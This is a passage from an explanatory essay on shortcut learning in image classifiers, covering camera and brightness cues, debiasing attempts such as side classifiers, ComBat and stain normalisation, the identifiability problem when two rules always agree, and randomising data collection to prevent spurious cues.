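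These traces can affect a network's answers. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then had networks use one picture of each pair to search for the other. The networks did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the search picture. For one network, the success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85 per cent.

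The traces were generally strongest in networks that had learned to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. They were weakest in self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by comparing heavily altered copies of a picture. Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-based network with and without augmentation and found that augmentation reduced the traces. They could not establish the cause for the other networks, many of which have private training data.

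### Edges, large collections and heatmaps

The evidence on convolutions is mixed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut pictures into a grid of 36 patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy, but it kept 92 per cent when the researchers converted the pictures to greyscale instead. This fits Branwen's claim that convolutional networks look for edges and shapes. But the same design generally relied more on colour when trained on medical pictures, so the preference for shape depends on the data as well as the design. Greyscale pictures also keep their differences in brightness, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether convolutions use brightness. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's network, which classified circles by their grey level, is more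 direct evidence that they can.

Branwen's argument about large collections is convincing for average brightness. With 1,000 classes, a scale from 0 to 255 leaves about a quarter of a grey level for each class, and ordinary photographs vary far more than that. But many developers adapt a network pretrained on a large collection to just two classes, and one number may be enough to tell those apart. Branwen expected such a network to keep its preference for edges.

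Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested pretraining with six networks designed for microscope slides of tissue. They left the networks unchanged and trained small classifiers on the networks' output, for example to distinguish two types of breast cancer. Each task used slides from two hospitals. In the training sets, the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to complete, while the number of slides stayed the same. The test sets had no link between hospital and diagnosis.

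Accuracy fell as the link became stronger, but by very different amounts. On the breast cancer task, accuracy averaged over the whole range was between 59 and 91 per cent, depending mainly on the pretrained network. Some of that spread reflects how good the networks were to begin with. The two that held up best on this task had learned from text as well as pictures, but Ramos and colleagues had found networks of that general kind the most sensitive to the camera. The type of pretraining alone therefore doesn't predict how much a network will rely on a shortcut.

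Branwen's remaining reason is that somebody would notice the problem. He expected a brightness detector's filters to look like random noise and its heatmaps to highlight nothing in particular. But the heatmap of a pure brightness rule can be a faint copy of the photograph, which looks reassuring. He also suggests a better test, which is to have the network mark the tank's pixels. A network that measures only total light cannot do this, but developers who need only a label for each picture have little reason to run the test.

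### Training a network to ignore a cue

If changing the pictures isn't enough, developers can try to remove the cue from the network's features. Bissoto, Valle and Avila tried this on pictures of moles and melanomas in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020). They labelled seven possible cues by hand, including dark corners, rulers and ink marks. They then built a training set in which these cues strongly predicted cancer and a test set that reversed the link.

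Their method adds a side classifier for each cue, which tries to detect the cue from the network's features. Training improves the side classifiers but changes the features in the direction that makes their job harder. The researchers compared this with replacing everything around the lesion by the average training picture. The table gives the AUC for a ResNet18:

| Method | Cues reversed | Second collection, same type of picture | Second collection, ordinary photographs |
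|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Side classifiers | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The side classifiers helped a little on every test, but left the network near chance when the cues were reversed. Replacing the background helped more on that test but slightly lowered the AUC on the second collection. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the method was not ready for skin lesions. In the original data, none of the seven cues was strongly linked to the diagnosis. They suspected that the more important cues were differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see and therefore can't label by eye.

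Later attempts in other fields have also had mixed results. Hiding the source of an image does not necessarily make a network work on new sources. Sypetkowski and colleagues used a side classifier to hide the batch in their cell images. Identification of the batch fell to chance, but accuracy on new batches also fell, from 75.1 to 71.2 per cent. Rescaling the network's internal features separately for each batch raised accuracy to 87.1 per cent, even though the batch could still be identified 16.4 per cent of the time.

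Pathologists' slides differ in colour because laboratories stain tissue differently. *Stain normalisation* adjusts the colours to a common standard. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) reports that stain normalisation improved pretrained networks in only some tests on data unlike their training data. According to *SemaNorm* (2026), the usual methods also shift the features of networks that already tolerate differences in staining, which suggests that these methods alter more than colour.

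Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard correction that estimates each hospital's offset and scale in the network's features and removes them. ComBat lowered the average accuracy in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14.

One possible reason is that an offset correction works best when every source contains every class. Each batch of cell images contained all the treatments, so a batch's average contained almost no information about any particular treatment. If one hospital supplies all the cancer images and another all the healthy ones, the difference between their averages includes the effects of both the disease and the scanner, and subtracting each hospital's average removes both.

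### Two rules that never disagree

A complete link between cue and label creates a problem that no training method can solve from the data alone. Suppose that for every training picture $i$, a shape rule gives the answer $s_i$, a brightness rule gives the answer $b_i$, and both match the label $y_i$. Let $\ell$ be the loss for one answer. Then for any weights $w_i$ that a developer gives the pictures,

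$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(s_i, y_i) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(b_i, y_i).$$

No choice of weights can favour the shape rule. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*, which means that two explanations fit the data equally well, so the data cannot be used to tell which is right.

Methods that give more weight to unusual examples fail when the dataset has none. One of them, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. For the mugs and bowls, the groups would be dark mugs, light mugs, dark bowls and light bowls. Group DRO relies on giving more weight to light mugs and dark bowls, but the dataset has neither. In the two remaining groups, both rules classify every picture correctly.

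With even a few exceptions, brightness no longer predicts every training label, but the network may still rely on it. Delzer and Bender's 800 training images included 16 exceptions. Counting each of these 49 times would give them as much total weight as the other 784 images. But the network had memorised the exceptions, so their loss was probably small, and multiplying it by 49 may have little effect.

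The problem also remains when a network represents both features. Farndale and colleagues used pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, as Shah and colleagues had, and developed a pretraining method that makes a network learn from both halves. A classifier trained on the network's features then recognised the vehicle 68.4 per cent of the time, close to the 72.6 per cent for a network trained on vehicles alone. But they had to train the classifier on pictures in which the digit no longer predicted the class. They warn that a classifier trained on the usual pictures could still rely on the simpler feature, whatever the pretraining.

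Determining whether the brightness difference is a shortcut requires information from outside the dataset. A photographer might confirm that the exposure had nothing to do with the objects, and subtracting each picture's mean brightness is a way to act on that knowledge. The information can also come from new data in which brightness doesn't predict the label.

New data of this kind do not always need labels. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tissue slides, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone reveals the type. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a remedy that uses a different collection, with slices of 46 tissue types prepared with 13 stains and scanned on 7 machines. The researchers trained seven pretrained networks to match pictures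 of the same spot taken under different conditions. For each picture, a network had to find the match among pictures of 900 spots, all with the same stain and scanner, so recognising the scanner could not help.

They measured the result with a *robustness index*. Among the pictures whose features are most similar to a given picture's, let $SO$ be the number that have the same class but come from another hospital, and $OS$ the number that have another class but come from the same hospital. The index is $SO/(SO+OS)$. It rose for all seven networks, from 0.47 to 0.84 for the lowest scorer and from 0.86 to 0.91 for the highest. The researchers also used the index to choose which version of each network to keep, so these gains may be slightly overstated, but average performance on 38 separate classification tasks improved for every network too. The method needs matched pictures for each source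 of variation, so it can't be expected to remove a cue that nobody thought to vary.

### Mixing the classes during collection

The most reliable remedy is to collect the data so that the cue never predicts the label. The photographer would photograph all 1,000 mugs and bowls in random order. If the exposure changes halfway through, it changes for about as many mugs as bowls.

Random order also protects against changes that nobody suspects. Suppose a speck of dust lands on the lens after the 500th picture. The number of bowls among the last 500 pictures will be about 250, with a standard deviation of 7.9, so the rule "bowl if there is a speck" will be between 47 and 53 per cent accurate in about 95 of 100 random orders. The same calculation applies to a flickering lamp or a warming sensor, because it doesn't depend on what changed.

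The photographer has to randomise the order of individual objects, not of whole sessions. Tossing a coin to decide whether to photograph all the mugs or all the bowls first would still give each class its own session. If the project uses two cameras or sites, each should supply pictures of both classes in the same proportions. Recording the time, device and place of every picture also lets testers hold out whole sessions later.

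Sypetkowski and colleagues describe a large laboratory's experiment that randomised the position of each treatment on each plate and was repeated in full in every batch. For practical reasons, however, the laboratory divided 1,108 of the treatments into four fixed groups of 277, and the treatments in each group always shared a plate. A network that recognised a plate from its training data could therefore rule out three quarters of these treatments without using the appearance of the cells. Testing on new batches prevents this, because their plates were not in the training data.

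A test set can be randomised even when the training data can't. ObjectNet, described by Bissoto and colleagues, contains 50,000 pictures of objects that people photographed in their own homes, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Many leading ImageNet networks of the time dropped about 40 percentage points in accuracy on it. Unfamiliar viewpoints may account for much of that drop, so it does not measure shortcuts alone.

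Researchers can't assign diseases at random, so sick patients may differ from healthy ones in age or hospital. But they can process the samples in random order, which would have prevented the suspected fault in the ovarian cancer data. They can also include the same proportion of patients with the disease from every hospital. When Zech and colleagues balanced their X-rays this way, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on.
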